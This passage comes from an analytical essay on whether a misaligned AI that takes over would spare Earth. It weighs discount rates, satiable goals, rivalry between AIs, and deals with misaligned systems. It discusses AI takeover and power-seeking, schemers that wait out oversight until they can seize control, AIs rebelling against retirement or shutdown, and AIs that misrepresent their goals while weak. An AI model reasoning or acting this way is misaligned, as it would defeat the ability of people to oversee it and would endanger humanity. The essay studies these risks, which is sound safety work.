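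*EconEvals* fitted interest rates of 3.8% to 11.4% a year to current models. If an AI discounted its own goals at those rates, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it stood to gain by 0.3% to 0.9%, so even a large motivation in Greenblatt's sense might not be enough to outweigh the loss.

These figures assume a constant discount rate, and a hyperbolic discounter can behave very differently. If its initial rate, k, is 10% a year, a month's delay lowers the value of something due in the next few months by about 0.8%, but of something due in a million years by only one part in 12 million. An expanding AI gets most of its stars late, and the number of stars grows faster than hyperbolic weights fall. A hyperbolic discounter that wanted as many stars as possible would therefore expect nearly all its value in the far future, and would lose about as little from a month's delay as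 a patient AI does. Its high initial rate would matter only if it wanted something early.

### How much of the cosmos still counts

Ord points out that exponential discounting does not guarantee a finite total, because the value produced each year might also grow exponentially. An AI's industry would grow exponentially at first, and much faster than most discount rates. But once the AI has enclosed the Sun, its industry can grow only by reaching more stars. If its probes travel close to the speed of light, the volume it holds after t years is proportional to t³, and exponential discounting eventually outweighs any polynomial growth.

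If value is proportional to the volume held, year t contributes in proportion to t³ exp(−rt), where r is the discount rate. A volume growing as t³ has a yearly growth rate of 3/t. Each year contributes more than the one before until this growth rate falls to r, at t = 3/r. After that, the yearly contribution declines.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, the discounted value the AI gains each year peaks after 300 years. A sphere 300 light years in radius holds about 450,000 stars at the density found near the Sun. 99% of the AI's total value arrives within about a thousand years, and the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so the AI has almost no use for most of its galaxy. At 10% the peak comes after 30 years, when the AI has a few hundred stars. At 100% it comes after three years, too soon for a probe to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun.

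An AI exactly at Greenblatt's threshold would reach the peak after 250,000 years by this formula. In practice it would run out of stars in the Milky Way first. The next large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away, and by the time a probe arrived, the AI's discounting would have cut the value of each star by a factor of about ten trillion. So an AI can be patient enough to meet Greenblatt's threshold and still care almost entirely about the Milky Way.

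If the AI cares about less of the cosmos, Earth is a larger share of what it values, but the share is still tiny. Even the AI with a discount rate of 100%, which cares about little beyond the Solar System, would lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that value by giving up Earth's sunlight. It would lose nearly 200 million times as much from a month's delay.

### When an AI would rather use Earth up

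So far the AI has valued Earth as a way to grow faster, which makes sense only if it wants to grow. Suppose it can either turn a machine into something it values today or let the machine build more machines first. If industry doubles every T and the AI values a good half as much for each H of delay, waiting for a time t multiplies the amount it can produce by 2^(t/T) and the value of each unit by 2^(−t/H). An exponential discounter with a linear goal therefore prefers to consume at once only if its value half-life H is shorter than its industry's doubling time T.

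Few discount rates are high enough to make an AI consume resources now instead of investing them in industry. If industry doubles every week, the rate would have to be above about 3,600% a year. The threshold is about 830% for a doubling time of a month and 69% for a doubling time of a year. In the survey that psychologists use, the half-life for people, meaning the delay that halves a reward's value to them, is about 77 days. An exponential discounter with that half-life would invest if industry doubled weekly but start consuming if it doubled yearly.

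An AI that wants to consume resources values Earth as a stock of material and machines. If the value it places on a resource halves with each week of delay, it would value something that took three and a half months to fetch, the length of an efficient trip to Mercury, at about a thirty-thousandth of the same thing today. Giving up Earth would therefore mean giving up almost everything it valued.

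The change from one case to the other is gradual. If sparing Earth leaves the AI with a fraction q of its starting industry, the delay is T × log₂(1/q). Since value halves once every H, the AI keeps q^(T/H) of its total. Suppose it keeps a tenth of its industry:

- With weekly doubling and a 1% discount rate, it loses 0.06% of its value.
- With yearly doubling and a 10% rate, it loses 28%.
- When the half-life equals the doubling time, it loses 90%, exactly the share of industry it gave up.

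Economists have studied the same choice for fisheries and other living resources. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser examine when an owner does best by harvesting a species to extinction. This depends on whether the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential. When benefits are not proportional to the harvest, it also depends on the initial stock, and extinction is the best plan only if that stock is small.

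An impatient AI that gets less value from each extra unit it consumes in a given year might spread its consumption over time and keep a large industry running. This would not necessarily help people, because the AI's productive stock is its factories, which can run on a dead planet. A fishery owner who wants future catches, by contrast, has to keep some fish alive.

### Wanting little, but wanting it soon

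An AI that wants limited resources can still be impatient. Suppose an AI wants the output of one Sun and no more. Once it finishes a Dyson swarm, it gets the same value every year. If it discounts the future at a rate r and sparing Earth delays the swarm by a time D, it loses about a fraction rD of the total discounted value, as would an AI with an unbounded goal and the same discount rate. At a rate of 1% a year, both would lose about 0.08% from a one-month delay.

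The exception is an AI whose needs existing industry can meet immediately, since it would not have to wait for a swarm. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) mentions AIs that might want their original data centre to stay undisturbed and log high rewards forever. Earth could stay habitable with the waste heat from about 94 times humanity's present energy use, so an AI that needed less than this could get it without ruining the planet. An AI that wanted the Sun's whole output would need about 200 billion times this limit.

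In intermediate cases, an AI may get part of what it wants before the delay begins. It then loses only the discount rate times the length of the delay (rD), multiplied by the share of its value that is still to come. If a habitable Earth can supply 99% of what it values, then at a 1% annual discount rate it loses about eight parts in a million from a month's delay.

The forum comment *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* proposes giving an AI a satiable goal and a high discount rate. The AI would care only about how long a tungsten cube sits on the desk of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and would discount the future at 21% a year. The commenter chose this rate so that half the value would come in the first three years, while the AI was in use, and half in the rest of history. Someone could put the cube on the desk the same day, so sparing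 Earth would not delay the goal. If the AI instead wanted enough cubes to require the Sun's whole output, with the same three-year half-life, it would lose 1.9% of the value by waiting a month.

The cost of a delay also depends on what the AI discounts. The AI that wants one Sun discounts its satisfaction in each later year. But in *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill define an agent's wealth as what it owns plus the discounted value of its future payments, and only then apply the saturating curve. For an AI designed this way, a month's delay at 1% a year is like a 0.08% cut in wealth. If it expects wealth of ten times its scale of appetite, it loses about four parts in ten million of its satisfaction, roughly 2,000 times less than the AI that discounts satisfaction. So satiation can offset impatience, but only if the AI discounts resources before working out how satisfied they make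 it.

### Impatience as a brake on takeover

An AI must gain power before it can decide what happens to Earth, and an impatient AI might not try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists an adequate time horizon among the conditions for an AI to seek power, meaning that it must care about results far enough ahead to gain the power and then use it. If an AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task, breaking into extra computers may take too long to be worthwhile. Carlsmith expects most of the worst kinds of power-seeking to require a decent amount of patience, and he doubts that companies have much commercial reason to build AIs with unlimited horizons. But some useful tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, require looking well ahead.

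Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies this to AIs that want a high reward on the current training *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. An AI that gets its reward after building one piece of software probably can't take over the world before then. A takeover would be even harder for an AI that cared only about the reward from a single action, unless it could somehow collude across its separate actions. An AI that treats its entire deployment as one episode may have enough time.

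A deadline of this kind rules out any takeover that lasts too long. An exponential discount rate only makes success worth less. If a takeover lasts L years, the AI loses 1 − exp(−rL) of the prize:

| Discount rate per year | One-year takeover | Five-year takeover | Twenty-year takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012% | 0.001% | 0.006% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 39% | 86% |
| 100% | 63% | 99.3% | all but 2 parts in a billion |

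At discount rates of 10% a year and above, the table supports Greenblatt's view that impatience makes a long takeover less attractive. Across an 800-fold range of lower rates, from 0.0012% to 1%, however, an AI can be too impatient to accept a month's delay for a slight motive and still lose no more than 5% of the prize in a five-year takeover.

Even the discounting in the bottom row would not deter an AI with an unbounded goal. The Sun produces about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. If an AI with a 100% discount rate could capture all of it in twenty years, it would still value that more than 40,000 times as highly as having all of humanity's present energy supply immediately, so no realistic payment could compete. Impatience restrains an AI much more if it is also satiable, because people can then offer it close to the most it could want.

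Greenblatt also argues that impatient AIs would be more willing to accept deals. Suppose a satiable AI gives itself a 90% chance of winning power in five years, and a 60% chance of receiving a payment now that would satisfy it. Without discounting, it rebels. If it discounts satisfaction at 10% a year, rebellion is worth 0.9 × 0.61, or about 0.55 of full satisfaction, which is less than the deal's 0.6, so it takes the deal. At 1% a year, rebellion is worth about 0.86, so it rebels.

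This advantage disappears for Thornley and MacAskill's AI, which discounts resources before applying the utility curve. A universe discounted by 39% is still far more than the AI needs, so discounting barely makes rebellion less attractive, but it does increase the amount people must offer if they delay payment. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that an offer worth $394 today must rise to about $633 if the AI has to wait five years and discounts at 10% a year. At a continuous rate of 100% a year, the offer would have to be about $58,000, which is still cheap for the work of a very capable AI.

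People may want to delay paying a misaligned AI because they may need years to find out whether it kept its side of a deal. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal for bargaining with misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over, people would donate money to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. The foundation would keep most of the money invested until society was stable and people had better tools for finding out what the AI had done. According to the proposal, this suits AIs without high discount rates. But waiting makes the payment worth more to any AI whose discount rate is lower than the return on the investments. In an economy that doubles every year, even an AI with a 50% discount rate might prefer to wait.

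*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, mainly because an AI may doubt that people will keep a promise for years or let it keep its property. Payments the AI can use immediately avoid much of this problem and also appeal to AIs that care mostly about the near future.

A difference in patience can make a deal possible. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* starts from a case in which people form one bloc and AIs another, both value resources linearly, and neither discounts the future. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so they have nothing to trade. If only the AIs discount, people can offer them more now in exchange for keeping more later. The paper adds that AIs focused on the short term have less to offer in return, because they are less dangerous. The more useful case may be an AI with mixed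 concerns, like a person's. Such an AI might want power but give up trying to get it in return for the right concessions now.

Such a deal has to last as long as the AI is able to rebel. Suppose the cube AI expects a takeover to keep the cube off the desk for five years and then secure it forever. Even if the takeover were certain to succeed, it would be worth only 31% of the maximum, while cooperating would get the AI 50% from the first three years alone. But an exponential discounter applies the same discount rate in year three as it did at the start. If its developers then plan to retire it and remove the cube, rebellion offers up to 31% and cooperation offers nothing. To keep cooperation more attractive, the developers would have to leave the cube on the desk even after they stopped using the AI.

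Training can also favor AIs that lose little by waiting. In a takeover scenario that Redwood Research discusses in its case for satisfying AI preferences that require little, developers repeatedly catch an AI misbehaving and train it to stop. Each round produces an AI that is harder to catch or more patient, until it can seize control permanently. This process would remove AIs that grab what they want too early, but an AI with a discount rate of 0.1% a year could wait five years for a safe opportunity and lose only 0.5% of the value of what it would gain.

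## What a delay costs an agent racing against rivals

Competition can make an AI with no time preference act as if it discounted the future, because a rival can take whatever it leaves unclaimed while it waits.

Christiano thought conflict between rival AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Expanding a couple of days faster can win one AI a much larger share of resources, even though it gains the AIs as a group almost nothing. AIs at war might also have to grow fast, or seize what people own, to avoid losing. All this assumes that several AIs hold power for a while, which Soares doubted.

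### How a late start shrinks an AI's share

Take two AIs with industries of equal size that double every T. If one spares Earth and falls behind by a time D, its rival will always have had that much longer to grow, and will be 2^(D/T) times as large. The late AI's share of their combined industry is

share = 1 / (1 + 2^(D/T))

With no delay, the agent's share is a half. A delay long enough for the rival to double in size cuts that share to a third. Two doublings cut it to a fifth, and ten cut it to about a thousandth.

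| Doubling time | Share after a day's delay | After a week's | After a month's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 47.5% | 33% | 4.7% |
| 1 month | 49.4% | 46% | 33% |
| 1 year | 49.95% | 49.7% | 48.6% |

If the delay comes only from having a smaller start, the doubling time T doesn't affect the AI's final share. An AI that keeps a fraction q of its industry falls behind by T × log₂(1/q) and ends up with q/(1 + q) of the total. If it keeps a tenth, it gets one eleventh of the total, whether it is 23 days behind or more than three years. When growth is fast, a lone AI loses little by sparing Earth, because the delay is short. In a race, faster growth doesn't reduce the loss, because each day of delay lowers the AI's share by more.

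The result is similar if the delay comes from slower growth in space. In the earlier example, an AI respects Earth's heat limit, does its next 6.6 doublings in space at two weeks each, and finishes 6.6 weeks late. A rival that ignored the limit would by then also be in space and doubling every two weeks, so the AI that spared Earth would be 3.3 doublings behind, with about 9% of the total.

If the AI is delayed by a short time D, it loses about 0.35 × D/T of what it would have had, where T is the time industry takes to double. The AI therefore acts as if it had a discount rate of about 35% a year if industry doubles every year, and about 1,800% a year if industry doubles every week. With many equal rivals, the rate roughly doubles, approaching the growth rate of industry. Greenblatt's threshold for effective impatience is 0.0012% a year, so the rate in almost any close race far exceeds it.

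The gap could also widen. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy that grows faster as it gets larger, because it can turn output into AI workers and robots that produce still more. In its simplified version, output follows Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size, k is a constant and t is time. An AI that starts 10% smaller than its rival is less than half the rival's size once the rival has grown tenfold. Once the rival has grown a hundredfold, it is twelve times as large as the AI. No real economy can follow this curve for long, because output would become infinite in a finite time.

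### When an early lead lasts

A lead in industry matters in the long run only if the leader can turn it into something permanent. If two AIs each own half of the solar system and can defend it, an AI that starts a month late will fill its share with industry a month after its rival, and from then on the two will be equal. The late AI loses a month, just as it would if it had no rival.

If nobody owns the solar system yet, the leader can claim more of it before its rivals arrive. Forethought makes this point about countries. A country with a technological lead would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. But if the country held 90% of world output when it claimed the solar system's resources, it could keep 90% of them permanently.

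The leader might even get a larger share of resources than it has of industry. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could seize over 90% of the solar system. A 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast lists several advantages of moving first, including access to scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, and material already in space that needn't be launched from Earth.

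An AI that falls behind its rival might catch up by copying it. A country behind the frontier can grow quickly by adopting what the leader invented, and Forethought considers this the best reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the rest. This reason is weaker for AIs. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* pointed out that when AIs do all the sensitive work, no human employees are left to leak secrets and no human spies to steal them. And if the late AI is behind only because it spared Earth, it may already have the same technology as its rival, leaving it nothing to copy.

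A lead within the solar system could also determine who gets the galaxies. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place and can see each other's plans. The richer group can send a probe of the same mass to every destination the poorer group chooses, and use its extra energy to get there first. The poorer group then gets nothing, instead of the one-third or one-eleventh that the share formula gives it.

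This result has some exceptions. Collisions with dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely go, and once both sides reach that limit, extra energy stops helping. The success of each launch is then roughly a matter of chance, and the poorer group may win some galaxies by luck or by launching in secret.

The richer group can lose by heading straight for the target. In one of Sandberg's examples, it has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends a probe directly to a target 200 light years away, which takes 240 years. The poorer group's probe would take 361 years if sent directly, but the group can reach the target in 214 years if it first collects resources from nearby stars. To win, it has to collect for between 7 and 40 years. A careful richer group would prevent this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

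### What one AI loses and what they all lose

Suppose sparing Earth takes a month, industry doubles every week, and early shares become permanent. Each of two equal AIs then faces this choice:

| | Rival spares Earth | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This AI spares Earth** | gets 50% | gets 4.7% |
| **This AI does not** | gets 95.3% | gets 50% |

If two rival AIs both spare Earth, each finishes a month late and loses about one part in 60 billion of what it would otherwise own. If only one spares Earth, that AI loses more than 90% of what it would otherwise own. Each AI does better by racing, whatever the other does, although they gain almost nothing if both race. If both value human survival at more than that one part in 60 billion, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would prefer both sparing Earth to the race they end up in.

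A wish that slight will not stop the race, though. An AI whose rival is sparing Earth will do the same only if it values human survival at more than 45% of everything the two could own. If the rival is not sparing Earth, an AI that holds back gives up resources without saving the planet, because the rival's factories will ruin it anyway. To save Earth, the AI would have to stop the rival, which takes a large industry.

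A delay matters less when growth is slower. With a doubling time of a year, an AI that spared Earth when its rival did not, and was delayed a month as a result, would still get 48.6% of the total. Valuing Earth's survival at about 1.4% of the total would be enough reason to spare it. But slow growth also tends to make the delay longer, and if the AI has to give up half of its starting industry, its share falls to a third again.

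### Rivals met after a billion years

An AI with no rival on Earth might still have rivals elsewhere. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how far away they are, starting from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. If life has to get through several very unlikely steps to reach humanity's level, most advanced life should appear long after today, on planets around stars that outlast the Sun.

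Their explanation is that "grabby" civilizations set a deadline for others to appear. A grabby civilization expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and prevents others from arising there. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before these civilizations filled the universe.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's three parameters from observation. They take the first, the number of unlikely steps, from the history of life on Earth. They estimate the second, how often grabby civilizations arise, by treating humanity's date as a typical one for such a civilization to begin. They infer that the third, expansion speed, is a large fraction of the speed of light because we see no grabby civilizations, and slower ones would be visible long before they arrived. On these estimates, our descendants could meet grabby aliens in roughly 200 million to 2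 billion years.

A month's delay matters very little in a race like this. As in the earlier example of aliens expanding at nearly the speed of light, the border moves by half the distance light travels during the delay, here half a light month. If the two meet a billion years from now, the AI loses about one part in 8 billion of its territory, ignoring the expansion of space. Over Hanson and colleagues' whole range of meeting times, the loss is between one part in 1.6 billion and one part in 16 billion.

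The difference between near and far rivals comes from how each grows. An industry that doubles every week is 20 times as large after a month, so a neighbor with a month's lead is far ahead. A civilization spreading between galaxies can't double every week because it can only advance as fast as its probes travel, so a month's lead gives it one extra light month of distance.

The aliens might be closer than the model implies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand while leaving little for telescopes to see, which would make an empty-looking sky weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues also allow for this possibility and predict that the aliens would then be expanding more slowly.

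Rivals would have to be remarkably close for a month's delay to matter. The AI would lose one part in a million of the resources it could otherwise claim if it met them about 125,000 light years from Earth. For that to happen, they would have to set out at about the same time as the AI from 250,000 light years away, a tenth of the distance to Andromeda. Civilizations could have arisen at any time over billions of years, so such close timing would be an extraordinary coincidence.

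### Why competition for territory favors speed

Competition can also change what kind of agent expands. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who send "seeds" from one "oasis", such as a star, to others. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. In the model, colonies act independently, their values vary, and their technology has stopped improving. The process also lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

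Under these assumptions, the colonists at the frontier travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever the original colonists wanted. On average, only one of the seeds that leave an oasis survives to start a new colony. If more survived, some of their descendants could travel faster by accepting heavier losses, and would pull ahead of the rest. *The Great Filter*, another of Hanson's essays, makes the general point that colonists who travel too slowly or stay too long become outnumbered.

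These colonists are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the frontier, but they discount returns that fall behind it. In two versions of the model, Hanson finds that colonists should not launch seeds until growth at home has started to slow. An AI that followed this rule would use its starting planet intensively before going anywhere else.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. Colonists first use the resources that support rapid growth and ignore those that would contribute to growth too slowly. On Earth, the factories, ores and surface water that people depend on could support rapid growth, so colonists would use them first. They would ignore the rock deep below the crust, which takes too much energy to dig out.

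Sandberg reaches a milder conclusion about waste from different assumptions. He assumes that civilizations can turn mass into energy and that their probes can copy themselves on arrival. He also assumes that civilizations keep whatever they claim, because a defender can destroy its resources rather than let an invader have them. Probes travel between galaxies in long jumps, so selection has few generations in which to act.

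Competition still rewards speed in this model, but reaching high speeds takes only a small share of the universe's resources. A probe at 87% of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as its mass would release if fully converted to energy. Raising that kinetic energy 100 million times would mean collecting resources from a region only about 464 times as wide. One solar system is enough for the slower probes, so the faster ones would need at most 100 million solar systems, or about a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way.

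Sandberg's assumptions seem closer to what an AI would do. Software can check its copies for errors, so its goals need not drift as those of living things do. An AI that valued something besides expansion could expand as fast as the fastest colonists until nothing was left to claim, and only then use its galaxies for what it valued.

That kind of patience would preserve distant galaxies, but it would not help Earth. The AI can decide what to do with a remote star after the race is over, but it needs Earth's industry most at the beginning. If it ruins the planet to get ahead, it can't make up for that later by being generous to the people who lived there.

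### Agreeing to spare Earth

If every rival spares Earth and is delayed by the same amount, nobody's share changes. Any AI with a slight wish to keep people alive would then benefit from an agreement to spare Earth, and an AI without that wish would lose almost nothing by joining. So the race would lead AIs to kill people only if they failed to agree or couldn't trust each other to comply. Greenblatt points out in the Redwood Research notes that restraint by some AIs is not enough, because any others that want to expand fast will do so unless the rest reach an agreement with them or fight them.

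Hanson (2008) thinks coordination will be just as important to the more distant future, because whether our descendants strip their surroundings or live sustainably depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. In nature, coordination is only local, among the genes in a body or the members of a tribe, and larger groups compete.

Only the AIs near Earth would have to join an agreement about it, and signals between them take minutes. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion of the cosmic commons, Hanson argued that even a region that coordinated internally would fear falling behind neighboring regions. Wei Dai asked whether this pressure would apply only at the borders and leave the interior fairly calm, but Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for very long. For AIs in the solar system, however, the nearest outside competitors are probably hundreds of millions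 of light years away, so a month's delay would barely affect competition with them.

Avoiding war would also give the rivals a much better reason to negotiate than Earth would. A war could destroy a large part of what they were fighting over, so they would probably want to divide the solar system peacefully if they could. Once they had settled the shares, they would have no reason to race, and they could agree to spare Earth while giving up little.

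Sparing Earth might delay some AIs more than others. Suppose two AIs start with equal industry, but one already has factories on the Moon and would keep half of its industry if it spared Earth, while the other would keep only a tenth. The first would then have five-sixths of their combined industry. The second would refuse to spare Earth on those terms, but the two could agree to divide the solar system equally, however fast each grew. Sparing Earth barely reduces the total they have to divide, so there is enough to compensate the second AI.

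Making such a promise credible is harder. Forethought suggests that countries might use AI-based technology to commit themselves never to break up an alliance. AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor to enforce the agreement. But an AI would have to show that the code it revealed was the code running on every machine it owned.

Checking compliance on Earth should be fairly easy, because any industry large enough to overheat the planet gives off a lot of heat. Checking it in space is harder, and fast growth leaves little time to respond. Suppose the AIs agreed to stop growing while they moved people into shelters, but one secretly kept doubling every week. After a day, it would be 10% ahead. After a month, it would be 20 times as large as the others, and they could no longer punish it.

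A majority might also turn against a minority. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If larger economies grow faster, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anyone. But they might instead accept the risk of being outgrown later, or trust a shared ideology to hold their bloc together.

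By the same arithmetic, a majority that wanted to spare Earth could do so without falling behind. If two of three equal AIs traded freely, they could give up almost half of their combined industry and still be larger than the third. They would also have to stop the third from ruining the planet.

Timing may be the biggest obstacle to an agreement between rival AIs. They would have to make it before one of them was far enough ahead to ignore it, possibly during a chaotic takeover and without knowing each other's strength or goals. Sandberg warns that groups spread over large distances can no longer enforce coordination, so they need good ground rules before they lose contact. If industry doubled every week, AIs in the solar system might have only a few weeks to agree on those rules.

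### Why satiable AIs might still race

Even AIs with satiable goals can have a reason to race. If each wants only one asteroid, there are plenty for everyone, but each AI also has to keep its asteroid, and whether it can do so depends on how strong it is compared with its rivals.

Suppose the AIs will eventually fight, the winner takes everything, and each AI's chance of winning equals its share of their combined industry. An AI that wants only one asteroid has a chance of 1/(1 + 2^(D/T)) of keeping it, the same formula as before. If industry doubles weekly, a month's delay cuts that chance from 50% to 4.7%. The AI loses the same fraction of its expected value as one that wants every galaxy in reach.

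The result changes if defending is easier than attacking. If an AI can hold its territory against any rival less than five times its size, it can fall almost 2.3 doublings behind and still be safe. That is about 16 days if the AIs double in size every week, and over two years if they double every year. A satiable AI could accept a delay of just under that long to spare Earth and lose nothing, while an AI with an unbounded goal would still lose most of its share.

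Sandberg's defender, who threatens to destroy its own resources, would also be safe from an invader that wanted only those resources. But the threat would not deter an invader that attacked out of fear, because such an invader wants the defender's industry destroyed.

Satiable AIs have more to gain from a reliable agreement than AIs with linear goals. An AI with a linear goal values a guaranteed half of everything the same as an even chance of getting everything, so it gains from peace only by avoiding the damage of war. An AI that wants one asteroid doubles its expected value by trading an even chance of survival for certain survival. But it would have to convince its rivals that it wanted so little, and an AI with unbounded ambitions would have strong reason to make the same claim while it was weak.

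## From the price of sparing Earth to the decision to spare it

The table below combines how much an AI wants with how impatient it is, assuming that sparing Earth would delay it by a month. The unbounded AI values resources linearly and can reach billions of galaxies, while the satiable one wants only the output of a single star. The impatient AIs discount the future at 1% a year. Each racing AI has an equal rival that does not spare Earth, and industry doubles every week.

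| | Patient | Impatient | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unbounded** | Share cost: about 1 in 10³⁰. Delay cost: 1 in 60 billion | Share cost: under 1 in 2 billion. Delay cost: 0.08% | Share cost: about 1 in 10³⁰. Delay cost: about 90% |
| **Satiable** | Share cost: almost nothing. Delay cost: almost nothing | Share cost: under 1 in 2 billion. Delay cost: 0.08% | Share cost: almost nothing. Delay cost: up to about 90% |

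The share cost here counts only Earth's sunlight, and the delay cost leaves out any danger the AI faces while it waits.

An AI from the first column that wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't care when it gets them loses about a third of a galaxy by waiting a month, out of about 20 billion within reach. A respondent to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a forum survey from December 2025, put the loss even lower, at about one part in a trillion, but added that a significant discount rate could change the answer. A risk of losing everything could also change it, since even a one-in-a-billion yearly risk outweighs the galaxies lost by waiting.

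An AI from the second column might want only one Dyson swarm around the Sun. It wants far less than the paperclip maker, but a month's delay would lose it a fraction of its value about 50 million times as large as the fraction the paperclip maker would lose. It would avoid this loss only if a habitable Earth could immediately supply what it wants.

In the third column, even a patient AI that wants a single asteroid can lose about 90% of its expected value if it has to fight to keep that asteroid. It loses nothing if defence is easy enough for it to hold off a rival twenty times its size.

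### The decision rule

An AI that compares its options by their value to itself will spare Earth if

gain from sparing Earth > share cost + delay cost + cost of any added danger

with each term measured as a fraction of what the AI would get by using the planet freely. The gain can come from concern, meaning that the AI itself prefers a world with living people in it, or from trade, meaning that somebody gives the AI something it wants in return.

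The AI can also choose a weaker form of sparing. Suppose a patient AI would lose a year by keeping Earth habitable but only a month by moving everyone into shelters. If it cares about people and not about the planet, it gains the same amount either way and will choose the shelters because they delay it less. To keep the oceans liquid as well, it would have to value the living planet at about 1.8 parts in ten billion of everything it could own.

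People have little to trade after a takeover, but one economic analysis gives more reason for hope. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI, much stronger than humanity, that chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. Even when people can neither escape nor punish it, a sufficiently patient AI takes only part of what they make so that they keep producing. If people can threaten to produce no more than they need to live on, theft stops being profitable and the AI has to pay in advance.

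Patience helps people here for a different reason than before. A patient AI gives more weight to the goods people will produce later, so it gains more from keeping them alive. But this only holds if people can make something the AI can't get with fewer resources by other means. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects that a capable enough AI would take people apart once it could turn the same atoms into a better trading partner, and he compares people to horses after the invention of the car. The model may describe a period when AIs still depend on human labour, but that labour would give people little protection once robots can do every job.

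### If the AI is indifferent

An AI gains nothing by sparing Earth if it doesn't care whether people live and nobody pays it to spare them. It then has reason not to spare Earth if doing so would lose it anything at all. Soares and Yudkowsky have mainly argued this case. Their book's website answers the question *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* with the example of a pile of forty-one stones, which almost nobody keeps in the house, though almost anyone could. Similarly, most people don't supply the nearest anthill with sugar. Yudkowsky's example of the billionaire and the $77 makes the same point.

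Such an AI gets nothing in exchange for sparing Earth, so even a tiny loss is enough reason not to spare it. A patient AI would still lose one part in 60 billion. A nearly satisfied one, with the smoothly saturating curve and ten times as many resources as its scale of appetite, would still lose about 8 parts in a quadrillion from a month's delay.

An AI with a hard cap and plenty to spare might give up nothing it values by sparing Earth. It would then have no reason to destroy the planet, but it would still need a reason to do the deliberate work of keeping it habitable. It would have to leave a gap in the swarm for sunlight and deal with the infrared radiation from the collectors, which, according to the If Anyone Builds It answer, would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

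This part of the argument is sound, and Christiano and Greenblatt largely accept it. But unless AIs are indifferent, it doesn't show that everyone would die. Christiano considers such indifference possible, but a less likely cause of human extinction than dangers such as war between AIs.

### If the AI cares slightly

If an AI would gain anything from using Earth's resources, the size of that gain matters. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, help aliens, or respect gods they don't believe in. If AIs have even a similarly faint concern for people, it could outweigh what they would gain from the extra resources.

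How weak an AI's concern for humans can be and still lead it to spare Earth depends on how heavily it discounts the future. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its value could accept a delay of five years if it were patient, but only about three seconds if it discounted the future at 1% a year. Even a patient AI willing to give up only a trillionth could accept less than two days, so it would not accept a month's delay. Christiano drew a similar line in a later exchange with Soares. He said that at a trillionth, people might survive only as stored records of their brains, but at a billionth he didn't think they had to die.

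Christiano's main evidence that a misaligned AI might care even that much is that humans do. People are the only clear example of intelligent minds so far, and he estimates that they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to protecting whatever weaker creatures exist. If an AI's preferences are as numerous and messy as those of humans, at least one may favour leaving people alone. Training would do almost nothing to remove such a small preference, and might well create one, because AIs learn by imitating people and developers reward them for seeming kind.

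Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit about people, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, explains that a small preference may not stay separate from the AI's other preferences. People who love nature might still remove parasites that cause agony if they could, and an AI that liked people might similarly want to edit them. Even an AI that set aside a billionth of the universe for "free people getting what they want" could interpret that goal disastrously. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them.

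Habryka doubts that an AI's kindness would protect the people who exist now, because an AI that thought hard about kindness might conclude that it had no special reason to favour them over better minds it could create. Christiano replied that kindness, as most people practise it, doesn't work this way. Someone who offers help and learns that the recipients would hate it normally tries something else, and can avoid murdering them without a theory of their deepest wishes. Soares was partly persuaded, and came to think it more likely that an AI would keep existing people alive but warp them, instead of killing them.

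The human example makes it hard to be nearly certain that an AI would have no concern at all. But the argument that an AI would have many untidy preferences applies equally to unwelcome ones. An AI could have a slight wish to turn Earth into a monument, or to fill it with people who always approve of what the AI does. When the AI would give up so little by sparing Earth, a slight preference of this kind could also decide what happens, so the gain in the decision rule can be negative.

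### Caring slightly and setting aside a slight share

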